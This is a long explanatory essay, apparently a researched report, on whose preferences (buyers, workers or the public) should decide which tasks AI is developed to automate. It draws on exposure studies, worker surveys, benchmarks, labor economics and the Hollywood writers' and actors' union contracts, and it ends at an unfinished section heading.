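# Whose Preferences Should Decide Which Tasks AI Is Built to Automate

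## What it means to choose which tasks AI is built to do

On 29 March 2024, Joanna Maciejewska, a science-fiction and fantasy author, complained on X that AI was going in the wrong direction. She wanted it to do her laundry and dishes "so that I can do art and writing", but she saw the reverse coming. The post drew nearly 3 million views in less than a week, according to Upworthy's *Author explains why AI should do mundane jobs instead of art*. The next day she explained that she meant tasks people hate, such as doing taxes, and was not asking for an actual laundry robot.

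Her complaint is about development priorities, meaning which tasks laboratories, startups, funders and researchers choose to train AI systems on, test them on and sell them for. Surveys suggest that these are often not the tasks people most want done for them. People disagree about whether that is a problem and, if it is, whose wishes should guide the choice.

The remark mixes three questions. One is what AI can do, which depends partly on which tasks people have already chosen to train it for. Somebody replied to Maciejewska that art and writing are much easier for AI than washing dishes. If that fully explained the direction AI has taken, developers only followed the technology, and nobody chose the wrong direction. But it doesn't explain the case of taxes, which are paperwork and not physical work like washing dishes.

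People also disagree about what they want AI to do. Another respondent wanted it to clean the floors and windows and maybe cook, though many people cook for pleasure.

The last question is whose preferences should count. An author may want to keep writing while a company wants cheap copy, and measuring what AI can do or what each of them wants won't determine which of them should prevail. Alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human intentions, preferences or values, raises the same question, because someone has to decide which humans' intentions, preferences or values to use.

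### Tasks, exposure and preferences

A task is a distinct piece of work with its own result. A dental receptionist who answers the phone, finds a free slot and enters the patient's name is doing one task, booking an appointment. The receptionist's job is a bundle of such tasks, including greeting people, sending bills and chasing missed payments. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), an early estimate of how language models might affect work, took its tasks from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. The version it used lists 19,265 tasks across 1,016 occupations. Most surveys of what people want automated draw on the same database.

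The list describes occupations, so it leaves out tasks such as washing one's own clothes. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Exposure Scores* that it also has no separate category for the data workers whose labor goes into AI systems. They also argue that a list of tasks leaves out what connects them, such as judgment, trust and knowledge that nobody has written down. For example, a receptionist may know that one patient panics in waiting rooms and always give him the first slot of the day, which the entry "book appointments" does not capture. Eloundou and colleagues had already acknowledged that their analysis largely fails if most work does not really break down into tasks.

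Automation means that AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. At the dental practice, software answers the patient's call and fills the slot. Augmentation means that AI helps while a person stays responsible. In that case, the software suggests three slots and the receptionist picks one. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) illustrates the difference with two requests to a chatbot, "translate this into French" for automation and "let's write this report together" for augmentation.

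There is a lot of room between automation and augmentation. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) uses a five-level scale that runs from AI handling the task alone (H1) through an equal partnership (H3) to AI that cannot function without continuous human involvement (H5). It counts H1 and H2 as automation and the rest as augmentation. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, draws the line by how people talk to the model. Its *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) counts a conversation as automated if the user gives a plain instruction or keeps sending the result back for changes, for example to make an email more casual. A receptionist who has Claude redraft an appointment reminder three times is therefore automating by Anthropic's count, though many people would call that working together. Axios reported that 52% of work on the Claude site was augmentation,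 down from 57% a year before. Such percentages deserve some care because a different line would have given a different split.

Exposure is the degree to which current or near-term AI could perform a task or greatly speed it up, whether or not anyone uses it so. Eloundou and colleagues gave the term its most widely used measure. Human raters, and separately the model GPT-4, judged whether access to a language model would cut the time a task takes by at least half at equal quality. Each task got one of three grades:

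- no exposure (E0), if the model would save little time or make the result worse;
- direct exposure (E1), if a chatbot alone would halve the time;
- exposure with added software (E2), if somebody could build a tool on top of the model that would halve it.

An occupation's score then depends on how much weight the E2 tasks get. Suppose a hypothetical receptionist has ten equally important tasks, two graded E1, four E2 and four E0. Counting only the E1 tasks gives a score of 20%. Adding the E2 tasks at half weight, which was the paper's main measure, gives 40%, and adding them at full weight gives 60%. In the real data, raters graded about 15% of all tasks E1, and between 47 and 56% either E1 or E2.

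Eloundou and colleagues define "equal quality" as meaning that a third party, typically whoever receives the result, "would not notice or care" that a language model had helped. A patient who gets the right appointment has no complaint, so booking meets this standard. The measure leaves out whether the receptionist liked talking to patients, whether the software would replace or assist her, and whether any practice will buy it. Making reservations was also one of the tasks the raters had trouble judging, because older technology could already do it.

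Exposure scores also go out of date. The 2023 scores describe the models of early 2023, and Lund and colleagues report that when other researchers had three newer models apply the same rubric, average exposure differed 3.6-fold. A score may therefore depend as much on the rater as on the work. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (2026) adds that such measures give each task a number without showing how the rater arrived at it. Tests of actual performance avoid that problem but go out of date just as fast. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents (systems that carry out many-step work on their own) real freelance projects to complete. Agents completed only 2.5% of them acceptably when the index appeared in 2025, and Lund and colleagues note that this baseline moves as the models change.

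There are two kinds of evidence about what people want. The first is stated preference, which is what people say when asked. Shao and colleagues asked 1,500 US workers to suppose that an AI system could do one of their tasks completely, and to rate how much they wanted it to, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("entirely"). This rating is called automation desire. Stanford HAI's *What Workers Really Want from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a summary of the survey, gives scheduling client appointments as an example of a task workers were glad to hand over.

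Revealed preference is what people's purchases and use suggest they want, which can differ greatly from what they say they want. The ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation in the survey accounted for only 1.26% of use of Claude's chatbot in the winter of 2024–25. Shao and colleagues suspect that usage data mostly reflect early adopters. They may be right, but an occupation's share of total use also depends on how many people work in it, so the figure alone doesn't show that these workers were holding back from using it.

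Inferring what people want from purchases has a more basic problem. If the practice buys the booking software, the sale looks the same whether the receptionist rates booking at 5 or at 1, because it reveals the preference of the owner, who has the budget. Economists measure how strongly a buyer wants something by willingness to pay, the most a person would spend to have it, and that depends on income as well as desire. A receptionist who would love never to answer the phone again may have no money to spend on making that happen.

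### Where priorities get set

Before any software answers the dentist's phone, people have made choices at four points, and mostly they are different people.

The laboratories that build the underlying models decide what to train and test for. They rely heavily on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks that shape what developers train agents to do. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) matched 43 benchmarks containing 72,342 tasks to the occupations in O\*NET. The tests clustered in computing and mathematics, a field with 7.6% of US employment. Management got 1.4% of the test examples and legal work 0.3%, although people do most of the work in both fields on computers. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because programming tasks are easy to state and check. If they are right, convenience set much of the direction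 of AI, rather than what workers or buyers wanted. However, they counted test items, not training budgets, and they acknowledge that skill at software can carry over to other kinds of work.

Where a model's answers are hard to check, laboratories can pay for expertise. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) describes platforms that place lawyers, doctors and engineers with AI laboratories to teach models and grade their answers. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports on startups that pay white-collar professionals to teach their jobs to AI. Other firms sell practice environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model attempts a task and is rewarded for success. Halluminate, one of these firms, says on its page *RL Environments for Financial Services* that its first focus is "economically valuable workflows" in finance and consulting.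 Individual lawyers can turn down the $400 an hour, but the laboratories and their suppliers decide which professions to recruit from.

What a benchmark tests depends on how its tasks are chosen. OpenAI's GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both choose tasks by economic value. Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) instead built *JobBench* from the automation-desire ratings that Shao and colleagues had collected, creating 130 tasks in 35 occupations out of work that people wanted to hand over. For reporters, GDPval has the AI edit an article from sources already gathered. Reporters most wanted to hand over checking facts against reference materials, so the JobBench task has the AI reconcile years of water-quality records with government guidance. Money and convenience still affected the selection, because Li and colleagues ranked the occupations that passed the desire threshold by their total wages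 and kept only duties that they could digitize and grade.

Founders and investors choose which tasks startups build AI products for. Shao and colleagues used a language model to match companies backed by Y Combinator, a large startup investor, to the tasks in their survey. The companies clustered around software development and business analysis, and their activity diverged from what workers had asked for. The owner of the dental practice can buy a phone agent only if somebody has founded a company that sells them to dentists and somebody has funded it.

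Researchers choose what to study, within the limits of what grants and journals will support. When Shao and colleagues matched papers on AI agents to tasks in the same way, the task with the most papers, 1,169, was applying theoretical expertise to create or apply new technology. That task belongs to computer and information research scientists, whose work most resembles that of the researchers writing the papers.

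The last point is adoption. Eloundou and colleagues stress that technical feasibility does not guarantee it, since regulation, cost and habit can prevent it. In a household, the person who adopts a tool is often the person whose chore it is. Anthropic's June report shows much use of this kind, with personal conversations rising from around 35% of the total on weekdays to just under half at weekends, and recipe requests peaking at about 6 p.m. At work, the employer usually decides. Yijia Shao, who led the worker survey, told Stanford HAI that technical feasibility often drives these decisions, "yet workers are the ones most affected".

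The choices also constrain one another. The dentist can buy only what a startup has built, and the startup can build only on abilities that a laboratory has trained. Sales then influence what laboratories and startups try next. The receptionist has no say until the end of this process, and then only if her employer asks her.

### Who has a stake

Four parties have something to gain or lose when AI takes over a task: the person who does it, the employer or customer who pays for it, the person who receives the result, and the wider public. With laundry at home, the first three are usually the same person, which is part of why Maciejewska's example sounds obviously right. Writing is a harder case because the author does the work, a publisher pays for it and readers receive it, and the publisher might welcome a change that the author would hate.

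People's preferences about automating appointment booking at a dental practice divide in the same way. The receptionist may be glad to stop taking the calls, or may fear losing her job. The owner wants full slots and a smaller wage bill. Some patients would like to book at midnight, while others want to explain a toothache to a person. People who will never visit the practice can still care whether front-desk jobs remain a way into work, or whether it stays normal to reach a person by phone.

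There are four main views about whose preferences should guide developers. One is that buyers should decide, because their spending shows which tasks are worth automating. Another is that the people who do the work should decide which of their tasks to hand over. A third is that the public should decide, because the effects reach well beyond any one sale or workplace. The fourth is that some activities are worth protecting in themselves, whatever buyers, workers or voters prefer.

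## The view that buyers should decide

People can tick 5 on a survey of automation desire without giving anything up, but buyers give up whatever else their money would have bought, so a payment shows how strongly they want the product. Suppose two dentists both say they would love software that answers the phone, but one would pay $500 a month for it and the other wouldn't pay $20. Their survey answers would look the same, but a developer who tried to sell them the software would soon learn the difference.

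The second dentist may have a good reason. Perhaps nearly all her patients book their next visit before they leave. No database of tasks contains that fact. The economist Friedrich Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, called this knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", and thought that practically everybody has some that nobody else has. No central planner could collect it all. But people act on what they know when they buy or refuse to buy, and others can respond to the resulting prices without learning the reasons. Eli Dourado, in a summary also titled *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, concludes that statistical aggregates are a poor basis for allocating resources. A task's average automation-desire rating is such an aggregate.

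Hayek's argument works better for choosing among existing tools than for deciding what to invent. A product that nobody has built has no price, so founders and investors have to guess what people would pay for it. A survey might well improve their guesses.

Buyers also represent the people who need a task's result, whom task surveys leave out. In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) want developers to automate less and support workers more, but they grant that automation has made many useful things cheap and widely available. Measuring blood glucose once took a lot of expertise, and now people with diabetes do it at home with almost no effort. Some laboratory technicians may have enjoyed running those tests, but it is hard to believe that their enjoyment should have outweighed the convenience of everyone with diabetes.

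Other workers may also gain from automation. In *Do we want less automation?*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023) argue that automating some tasks can augment labor elsewhere. Time's *A Hidden Upside of AI Automation* explains their point that if AI takes over a task that needs a rare skill, less-skilled workers may become more productive and get jobs that were closed to them. Giving the skilled workers a veto over such automation would then hurt the less-skilled ones, who are usually paid less.

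### How developers pick their targets

Developers already describe their aims in terms of economic value. The 2018 charter of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition sets a threshold for what AI should be able to do, but not an order in which to automate tasks. It also doesn't specify who has to find the work valuable. Washing one's own dishes has no price and adds nothing to measured output, so Maciejewska's chores would barely count as economically valuable.

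In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), wrote that users should be able to accomplish "increasingly valuable tasks". He also wrote that key decisions about AI should come from democratic processes and not from AI labs alone. He didn't explain what should happen if voters and paying users want different tasks automated.

OpenAI used economic value to choose the occupations in its benchmark *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). It started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US output. In each sector, it picked the five occupations with the highest total pay among those whose work is mostly digital. An occupation met that standard if at least 60% of its O\*NET tasks, weighted by factors such as importance and frequency, can be done on a computer. The resulting 44 occupations together earn $3 trillion a year. Total pay depends on headcount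 as well as wages, so a large occupation with ordinary pay can qualify.

Experienced professionals then wrote tasks based on their own work. Patwardhan and colleagues put a dollar value on each task by multiplying the average time it takes by the occupation's median hourly wage. A hypothetical seven-hour report in an occupation with a median wage of $40 an hour would be valued at $280.

That $280 is what the labor costs, which can be very different from what the report is worth. The buyer might have been willing to pay ten times as much, or might have commissioned it out of habit. *Distorted Innovation* (Acemoglu, 2023) gives an example of how misleading spending can be. In the 2010s Americans spent about $10 billion a year on antibiotics and over $30 billion on dietary supplements, although no well-established studies show that the supplements work. Most patients with a serious infection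 would presumably have paid far more for antibiotics than they did, so a developer who ranked the two by spending would wrongly put supplements first.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is closer to real purchases. It uses 240 projects, mostly past jobs that the researchers bought from freelancers on Upwork, each with the client's brief, the finished work and its cost. One of its measures, "dollars earned", is the total cost of the human versions of all the projects that an AI agent completes acceptably. A $10,000 architecture or animation project therefore counts as much as fifty projects at the median price of $200.

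A developer who tries to score well on the index is trying to build AI that does paid freelance work from start to finish. Mazeika and colleagues recorded how long each project took and what it cost, but not whether the freelancer would have liked to keep doing that kind of work.

Both benchmarks leave out some work that buyers want. Mazeika and colleagues excluded physical labor, work whose results take time to judge (such as improving a website's search ranking) and work that reviewers couldn't easily assess on a web platform. They also dropped projects that require dealing with people. Patwardhan and colleagues left out manual work, communication between people and tasks that rely heavily on unwritten knowledge. Both benchmarks therefore exclude calming a nervous patient at the front desk, however much a dentist would pay for it.

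Checking takes a lot of people's time, even for the tasks that remain. GDPval's experts took over an hour on average to compare one set of results. An automated grader agreed with them 66% of the time, compared with 71% agreement between experts. Mazeika and colleagues found automatic grading unworkable and had people grade everything.

A developer can afford this for an occasional test, but hardly for training, where a model may make a great many attempts and each needs a reward. Software can test a piece of code in moments, so developers have a strong reason to train on programming before event planning, whatever buyers would pay for either. Wang and colleagues explained the clustering of benchmarks in much the same way.

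Someone who wants buyers to decide can accept much of this. What markets supply always depends on cost as well as on what people want, and a task that is cheap to automate may deserve to come first even if people would pay more for another. But buyers can only choose from what is on sale. If developers began with the tasks that were easiest to check, strong sales of coding tools show that people want them, but not that people would have chosen them over something nobody has built.

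Demand doesn't always push towards full automation either. In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) model a firm that chooses how accurate an AI system to pay for. Near-perfect accuracy can cost orders of magnitude more than good accuracy, which may be fairly cheap. The firm stops when further improvement would cost more than the labor it saves, and people do the rest. Applying the model to 420 tasks that involve computer vision, they estimate that a firm acting alone would find it worthwhile to automate about 11% of the labor cost of such work, mostly through partial automation of tasks.

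The share rises sharply if one system serves every firm that does the same task, because the firms split the cost of developing it. Developers who seek profit will therefore prefer tasks that many firms do in much the same way. Whether workers like a task matters to this calculation only if it affects their pay.

### Pleasant work and lower pay

Many economists think that how pleasant a job is affects its pay. People will accept a lower wage for pleasant work and want a higher one for unpleasant work, a difference economists call a compensating differential. The idea goes back to Adam Smith. Healthcare Economist's *Do more capable workers get better working conditions?* (2012) quotes the economist Sherwin Rosen, who defined these differentials as the wage differences "required to equalize the total monetary and nonmonetary advantages or disadvantages" of different kinds of work.

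In *The Equilibrium Approach to Labor Markets*, Rosen treats the labor market as a matching problem, in which workers choose jobs according to their tastes. Someone who loves talking to patients might accept slightly lower pay to work at a dentist's front desk, while someone who hates it takes a better-paid job in billing. If the dentist then automates the conversations, the front desk becomes a worse job and she has to pay more to fill it, so she has a financial reason to consider what her receptionist enjoys even if she never asks.

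This is hard to see in wage data because capable workers tend to get both better conditions and better pay, so a simple comparison can make it look as though pleasant jobs pay extra. *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), by the economist Scott Stern, avoids this problem by comparing several job offers to the same person. Among the postdoctoral biologists he studied, offers with more room for science came with lower pay, even when he looked only at jobs outside universities. The result depended heavily on comparing offers within each person, as one would expect if the best scientists get both more money and more room for science.

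These biologists chose among offers before they took a job. A receptionist whose employer changes her tasks in her sixth year may have no other offer to compare. Economists also lack dependable figures for most kinds of work, so a dentist or a developer can't look up what receptionists would pay to keep the phone calls. Lavetti (2023), in *Compensating Wage Differentials in Labor Markets*, calls the theory a cornerstone of labor economics but reports that the estimates have had persistent credibility problems. Following the same workers over time reduced the bias from unmeasured skill but revealed other biases.

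An invented example shows why it matters whether pay can adjust. A worker spends 10 hours a week on a task she enjoys, and she would give up $4 an hour, or $40 a week, to keep it. AI could do the task and save her employer $30 a week after all costs. She would keep her job and pay, and spend the 10 hours on something she neither likes nor dislikes.

If pay can adjust, she keeps the task. She can offer to take a pay cut of, say, $35 a week, which is more than the $30 the employer would gain by automating and less than the $40 she would lose. If pay can't adjust, the employer automates and gains $30, while she loses $40, leaving the two of them $10 a week worse off overall.

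Now suppose AI would save the employer $60 a week. She would not accept a pay cut that large, so the employer automates. The employer could pay her $50 a week in compensation, leaving each of them $10 better off. The table shows weekly gains and losses compared with before the AI was available.

| AI would save | What happens | Worker | Employer | Total |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| $30 | She keeps the task and takes a $35 pay cut | −$35 | +$35 | $0 |
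| $30 | Pay is fixed, so the employer automates | −$40 | +$30 | −$10 |
| $60 | The employer automates and keeps the saving | −$40 | +$60 | +$20 |
| $60 | The employer automates and pays her $50 | +$10 | +$10 | +$20 |

The first row is the good outcome in the $30 case, in the sense that nothing is wasted. But the worker is still $35 a week worse off than before the AI existed, because she now has to pay for something she used to get free. In the $60 case, the employer could compensate her, but nothing in the example makes that happen. Anyone who says automation is worth it at $60 is talking about the total, which may matter little to a worker who gets the third row instead of the fourth.

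Pay might not adjust, for many reasons. A minimum wage or a union scale can rule out the cut, and most employers set one rate for the whole job rather than for each task. The employer also can't observe that the task is worth $4 to the worker. The worker has a reason to understate its value to her if she expects to take a pay cut to keep it, and to overstate it if she expects compensation for losing it.

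### When the employer is the buyer

At work, the person who buys the AI is usually not the person whose task it takes over. Economists who favor following demand would reply that employers compete for staff, so a firm that automates the pleasant parts of its jobs will lose workers or have to pay them more. This is a decent reply where workers can easily leave, but it is much weaker in a town with one dental practice, or if every practice buys the same software in the same year.

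Acemoglu and colleagues add that managers may want more from automation than lower costs. Managers fighting a union may automate to depend less on its members. Even without a union, workers whose specialized knowledge is essential to a profitable product can usually command high pay, and managers can capture some of that money by making them easier to replace. A firm could then choose a technology that lowers its total output, as long as shareholders and managers gain enough from a larger share to make up for the smaller total. The purchase would then show that the technology makes money for the people who control the budget, not that AI does the work better or more cheaply in a way that helps everyone else.

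Payment also gives more weight to people with more money. Suppose a banker would pay $50 to be rid of an hour's paperwork and a cleaner would pay $5. Willingness to pay is only one way of combining people's wishes, and a developer who follows it will build for the banker, even though the cleaner may well hate the paperwork more. Acemoglu lists this type of problem among the ways markets can misdirect innovation, because a society may care about inequality but nothing in the market makes innovators take account of it.

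Economists usually answer that governments should address inequality through people's incomes and let them spend the money as they like. *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026), a blog post from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, recommends education, training, competitive markets and stronger safety nets instead of steering the technology. A cleaner with more money could outbid the banker for some things. But this answers the objection only where governments raise people's incomes, and developers are already choosing which tasks to automate, with incomes as they are.

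A better reply, at least for software, is that the rich don't use up what they buy. A paperwork tool built for bankers may work just as well for cleaners, and spreading development costs across many users can lower the price. The reply fails if the two groups need different tools. A program that handles a banker's investment income may not help with a benefits form.

### Whether markets replace too much labor

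Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo make the most developed objection to following demand. They accept that firms respond sensibly to prices but argue that one of the prices is wrong. In *Automation and Rent Dissipation* (2025), they study jobs that pay more than the worker could earn elsewhere, a surplus that economists call a rent. Rents can come from union contracts, licensing rules, bargaining, or an employer's decision to pay well so that people work hard.

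A hypothetical worker earns $30 an hour but could earn only $20 in another job, and a machine can do an hour of her work for $25. Her employer buys the machine and saves $5, while she moves to the other job and loses $10. The economy has spent $25 on a machine to free up an hour of labor worth $20 elsewhere, so it is $5 worse off. Firms have the strongest incentive to automate the very tasks where wages are furthest above what workers could earn elsewhere.

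Acemoglu and Restrepo looked for this pattern in US data from 1980 to 2016. Within the groups of workers most affected by automation, wages fell most between the 70th and 95th percentiles, where one would expect to find the jobs that pay rents. They also measured rents more directly, for example by how rarely people quit a job or how much pay they lost after being laid off. On average, automation pushed people out of jobs that paid about 35% more than they could get elsewhere. They estimate that cost savings from automation raised productivity by 3% over the period, and that the loss of well-paid jobs canceled 60 to 90% of the gain.

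Those large effects depend on a model in which Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that rents stay fixed when firms automate. They note an exception for workers and firms that bargain efficiently, much like the worker in the $4 example who offers a pay cut and keeps her task. They also exclude compensating differentials from their definition of rents, so the estimates don't count any enjoyment that people lost with their old tasks. If such losses were common, the total loss was larger than estimated. The data predate today's AI, and much of the automation they cover involved industrial robots and office software.

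Acemoglu extends the argument from what firms buy to what innovators create. If wages overstate the cost to society of using labor, inventors will earn too much from replacing workers and too little from helping them. Past advances also make the next advance in the same field easier, so an early lean towards automation can make further automation more likely. He adds that many researchers see matching human performance as the most coveted achievement, which gives them a reason unrelated to buyers to work on automation.

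The evidence is thinner for AI specifically. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that developers have built their businesses around selling automation to companies, and that the pursuit of AGI pushes them further in that direction. But they concede that "no authoritative estimates exist" of how much AI investment goes to automation, and they describe their own view of what firms are adopting as an informal assessment. Li and colleagues find that partial automation is often cheapest, which gives some reason to doubt that firms will replace people wherever they can. Acemoglu made the case against excessive automation again in July 2026, in *Automation Led to Economic Misery. AI Doesn’t Have To*, published in The Atlantic.

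The economist Joshua Gans, in *WTF is pro-worker AI?*, replies that anyone who wants to change the direction of technology should first show what the market fails to price. For fossil fuels that was pollution, but he doesn't think Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson have shown clearly enough what it is for AI. He also criticizes their definition of pro-worker technology as technology that makes human expertise more valuable. Expertise pays well partly because it is scarce, so anything that spreads it widely can lower the pay of those who already had it. Universal schooling lowered the pay of people who could already read, yet few people would call it bad for workers.

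Gans is right about the definition, but Acemoglu and Restrepo have given an answer on the missing price, at least for the past: firms pay a wage higher than the cost to society of using the worker. A defender of buyers could still blame whatever keeps the wage up, such as a needless license, and say that governments should fix that. This reply works for some rents, but it helps less where employers pay well to motivate people, because there is no rule to repeal.

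The AEI post argues instead that nobody can predict what a technology will do to jobs. Cash machines were expected to eliminate bank tellers, but they made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them and moved tellers into customer service. The example is a good warning against forecasting job losses from a list of tasks. But to judge whose wishes should count, we also need to know whether the tellers preferred customer service to counting cash, which the example doesn't show.

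The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. Acemoglu assumes that competing firms and scientists are best placed to try out new methods, and he concentrates on distortions that economists can measure because correcting those wouldn't require officials to pick winners. The AEI post cites Hayek to argue that private actors know more than planners because they are closer to the work. By that reasoning, a dentist is better placed than the government to decide what happens at a dental practice. But the receptionist is closer to her own work than the dentist is, and the dentist will learn which parts of the day she would miss only if her pay can adjust to reflect it or somebody asks her.

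## The view that the people who do the work should decide

A dentist can ask her receptionist which parts of the day the receptionist would miss. People who think workers should decide usually want more than this kind of consultation, but they differ on what else they want.

Suppose the dentist is thinking of buying software to answer the phone. If the receptionist has a right to be consulted, the dentist must tell her about the plan and listen to her views, but may then install the software anyway. If the staff have a right to bargain, the dentist must negotiate with them, and they can threaten to stop work if they dislike the offer. If they have a right to veto, the dentist can't install the software until they agree. Of these three rights, only the veto lets workers decide, and it only lets them refuse software that somebody else has built.

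The case for giving workers a say rests on what they know, what they stand to lose, and the authority employers have over them. These separate arguments support different rights.

### What workers know

A receptionist who gives a panicky patient the first slot of the day knows something that the software company doesn't. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) suggests that people can't put some knowledge of this kind into words. It draws on Harry Collins and Martin Kusch's 1998 distinction between two kinds of action. People do some things the same way every time, and a machine can copy those. Other actions have no fixed rule because a social group keeps changing what counts as doing them properly. Their example is writing a genuine love letter. The paper tentatively recommends leaving tasks to people, or at least keeping people involved, where AI can't learn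 the necessary knowledge. It adds that measuring those limits might help developers set priorities.

Developers don't seem to know what workers want unless they ask. *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (Ranjit, Swayamdipta and Zhou, 2026) found that developers emphasized politeness, strictness and imagination in AI systems, while workers wanted systems that were straightforward, tolerant and practical. People in less skilled jobs also have useful knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Economic Democracy* cites research on French garbage collectors which found that letting them deliberate about their work could make it more efficient.

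All this is a good reason to consult workers before anyone builds or buys the software, but a weak reason to give them the final decision, because other people also have relevant knowledge. The receptionist knows how the calls go, but the dentist knows the accounts, and the patients know whether they would rather book online.

The receptionist may not want to tell, however. If her answers help somebody replace her, she has a reason to keep quiet or exaggerate how difficult the calls are. An employer who wants honest answers may have to promise her something in return, such as a job or a share of the savings, which is already close to bargaining. In *The Demos of the Democratic Firm*, González-Ricoy and Magaña list workers' greater willingness to share information with managers as one reason that firms workers own or help run can perform well.

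### What workers lose

Suppose the invented worker from the last section, who would give up $40 a week to keep a task she enjoys, had a veto. If AI would save her employer $60 a week, the employer would have to pay her at least $40 a week to agree, and could afford to. If AI would save only $30, the savings wouldn't cover that payment, and she would keep the task without taking a pay cut. In both cases she is no worse off, and the task is automated only if that saves the employer more than the task is worth to her.

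The loss argument seems to support a veto, but a veto is harder to make work with forty workers. If each of them has to agree, each can hold out for most of the savings, and the deal may collapse even though everyone could have gained from it. A union can avoid this by making one agreement for all forty, but it may trade away a task that three people love to get a raise for the other thirty-seven. Collective bargaining probably fits this argument best, as long as the workers have enough power to give the employer a reason to bargain.

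The argument also covers too many people. Patients may lose something if the practice stops answering its phone, and a rival practice may lose patients if the software works well. González-Ricoy and Magaña object on these grounds to the "All-Affected Principle", which would give everyone whose interests a decision substantially affects a part in making it. Applied to companies, the principle would give competitors a say in running them. Loss alone therefore can't explain why the receptionist should have a say and the rival dentist shouldn't.

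### Who gives the orders

One difference is that the receptionist takes orders from the dentist, who decides how she spends much of her waking life and can often fire her if she refuses. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson calls companies "private governments" for this reason. She has the United States especially in mind, where many employers can dismiss people without giving a reason. *In Defense of Workplace Democracy* (Landemore and Ferreras, 2016) also compares the firm to the state. The argument is that if people should have a say in the government they live under, they should also have a say in the firm they work for. *Firms, States, and Democracy* (González-Ricoy, 2014) uses the comparison to answer the objection that employees lack the expertise to run a firm, since voters don't need to know how to run a ministry either.

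Critics reply that it is easier to leave a job than a country, which is true, though how much easier depends on what other jobs are available. They also say that owners may do as they like with their property. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the philosopher Christopher McMahon's answer that lending your friends a car doesn't give you authority over everything they do.

The authority argument works well when an employer gives people orders, but it is weaker for automation than for most other things employers do with AI. A dentist who makes her receptionist work with an AI assistant, or uses AI to watch her, is exercising authority over her. A dentist who lets software answer the phone has only stopped asking the receptionist to do it, although the dentist will also decide what the receptionist does instead.

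How strong a right this view supports depends on what one thinks is wrong with bosses' power. Some philosophers mainly want to prevent arbitrary power, and they might be satisfied with fair procedures and a chance to contest decisions. Others think people should take an active part in running the institutions they live under, and want workers to share the final authority. Even then, the authority would belong to the staff as a group, so hygienists who are tired of missed calls could outvote the receptionist.

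The usual worry is that giving workers this much power would make firms inefficient. González-Ricoy and Magaña cite a review of companies with workers' representatives on their boards, which found no effect or a slightly positive one on productivity and profitability. This is some reassurance about giving workers a modest say, but the representatives usually hold fewer votes than the shareholders' side, so the review doesn't show how a full veto would affect firms' performance.

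### What the screenwriters won

The best-known test of workers' say over AI was the Hollywood strike that the Writers Guild of America (WGA), the union of American film and television writers, began in May 2023. According to the Authors Guild's *WGA Agreement Introduces Key Protections for TV and Film Writers Against AI*, the studios were at first unwilling to negotiate about AI and offered annual meetings to discuss technology instead. Rather than accept consultation, the writers stayed on strike until September and got binding terms.

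The WGA's 2023 agreement lets each writer refuse to use a program such as ChatGPT to write scripts. A studio may still require her to use software that doesn't write, such as a plagiarism detector.

The other protections work mainly through pay and credit. A studio may still generate a screenplay with AI and hire a writer to rewrite it. But it has to tell her the text came from AI and pay her at least the minimum for a new screenplay, not the lower fee for a rewrite. The AI text doesn't count as source material when the parties determine her credit. These rules remove much of the reason for starting with an AI draft.

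Studios kept a good deal of control. A writer can refuse to use AI but needs the studio's consent to use it. The AI terms don't oblige a studio to hire a writer at all. A studio's only obligation regarding its wider AI plans is to meet with the Guild at least twice a year if the Guild asks.

It is hard to tell how well the terms work, because studios may never have tested them. After meeting every major studio, the Guild had seen no evidence that they were using AI to generate written material, according to its magazine, *Written By*. The terms may have deterred the studios, or the AI scripts may not have been good enough to use.

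The agreement also doesn't govern how developers build models. AI companies didn't sign it, and the studios own the copyright in the scripts. On training, the two sides only reserved whatever legal rights they had. The Guild has since turned to lobbying and court filings. WGA's *Artificial Intelligence* lists these efforts, including support in October 2026 for The New York Times in its case against Microsoft and OpenAI. Even if they fully succeeded, writers would gain power over the use of their scripts as training data, but not a say in whether a laboratory should try to build a model that writes screenplays.

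The WGA's next contract moved a little way in this direction. Members ratified it in April 2026 with 90% in favor, and it runs until May 2030. It keeps the earlier protections and requires studios to notify the Guild in writing when they sell an outside company a license to train a commercial, public AI system on writers' scripts. The Guild can then ask for a meeting to discuss the license, including "remuneration, if any", but it can't block the license, and the wording doesn't guarantee that writers will be paid. A studio that trains a model for its own use doesn't have to notify the Guild. The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* said licensing had become "slightly more onerous" for studios, which seems fair.

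Actors got closer to deciding whether AI should do the work at all. Under the contract they ratified in June 2026, producers may use AI performers only if they add "significant additional value" compared with a live actor or that actor's digital double, according to *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify Contract With AI Terms and Pension Merger*. The contract also provides for arbitration, and the union expects the two terms together to limit AI performers to a few unusual cases. Actors can't veto an AI performer if the producer shows the added value, but the burden of showing it is on the producer, which is not the case under the writers' terms.

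### Works councils in Germany

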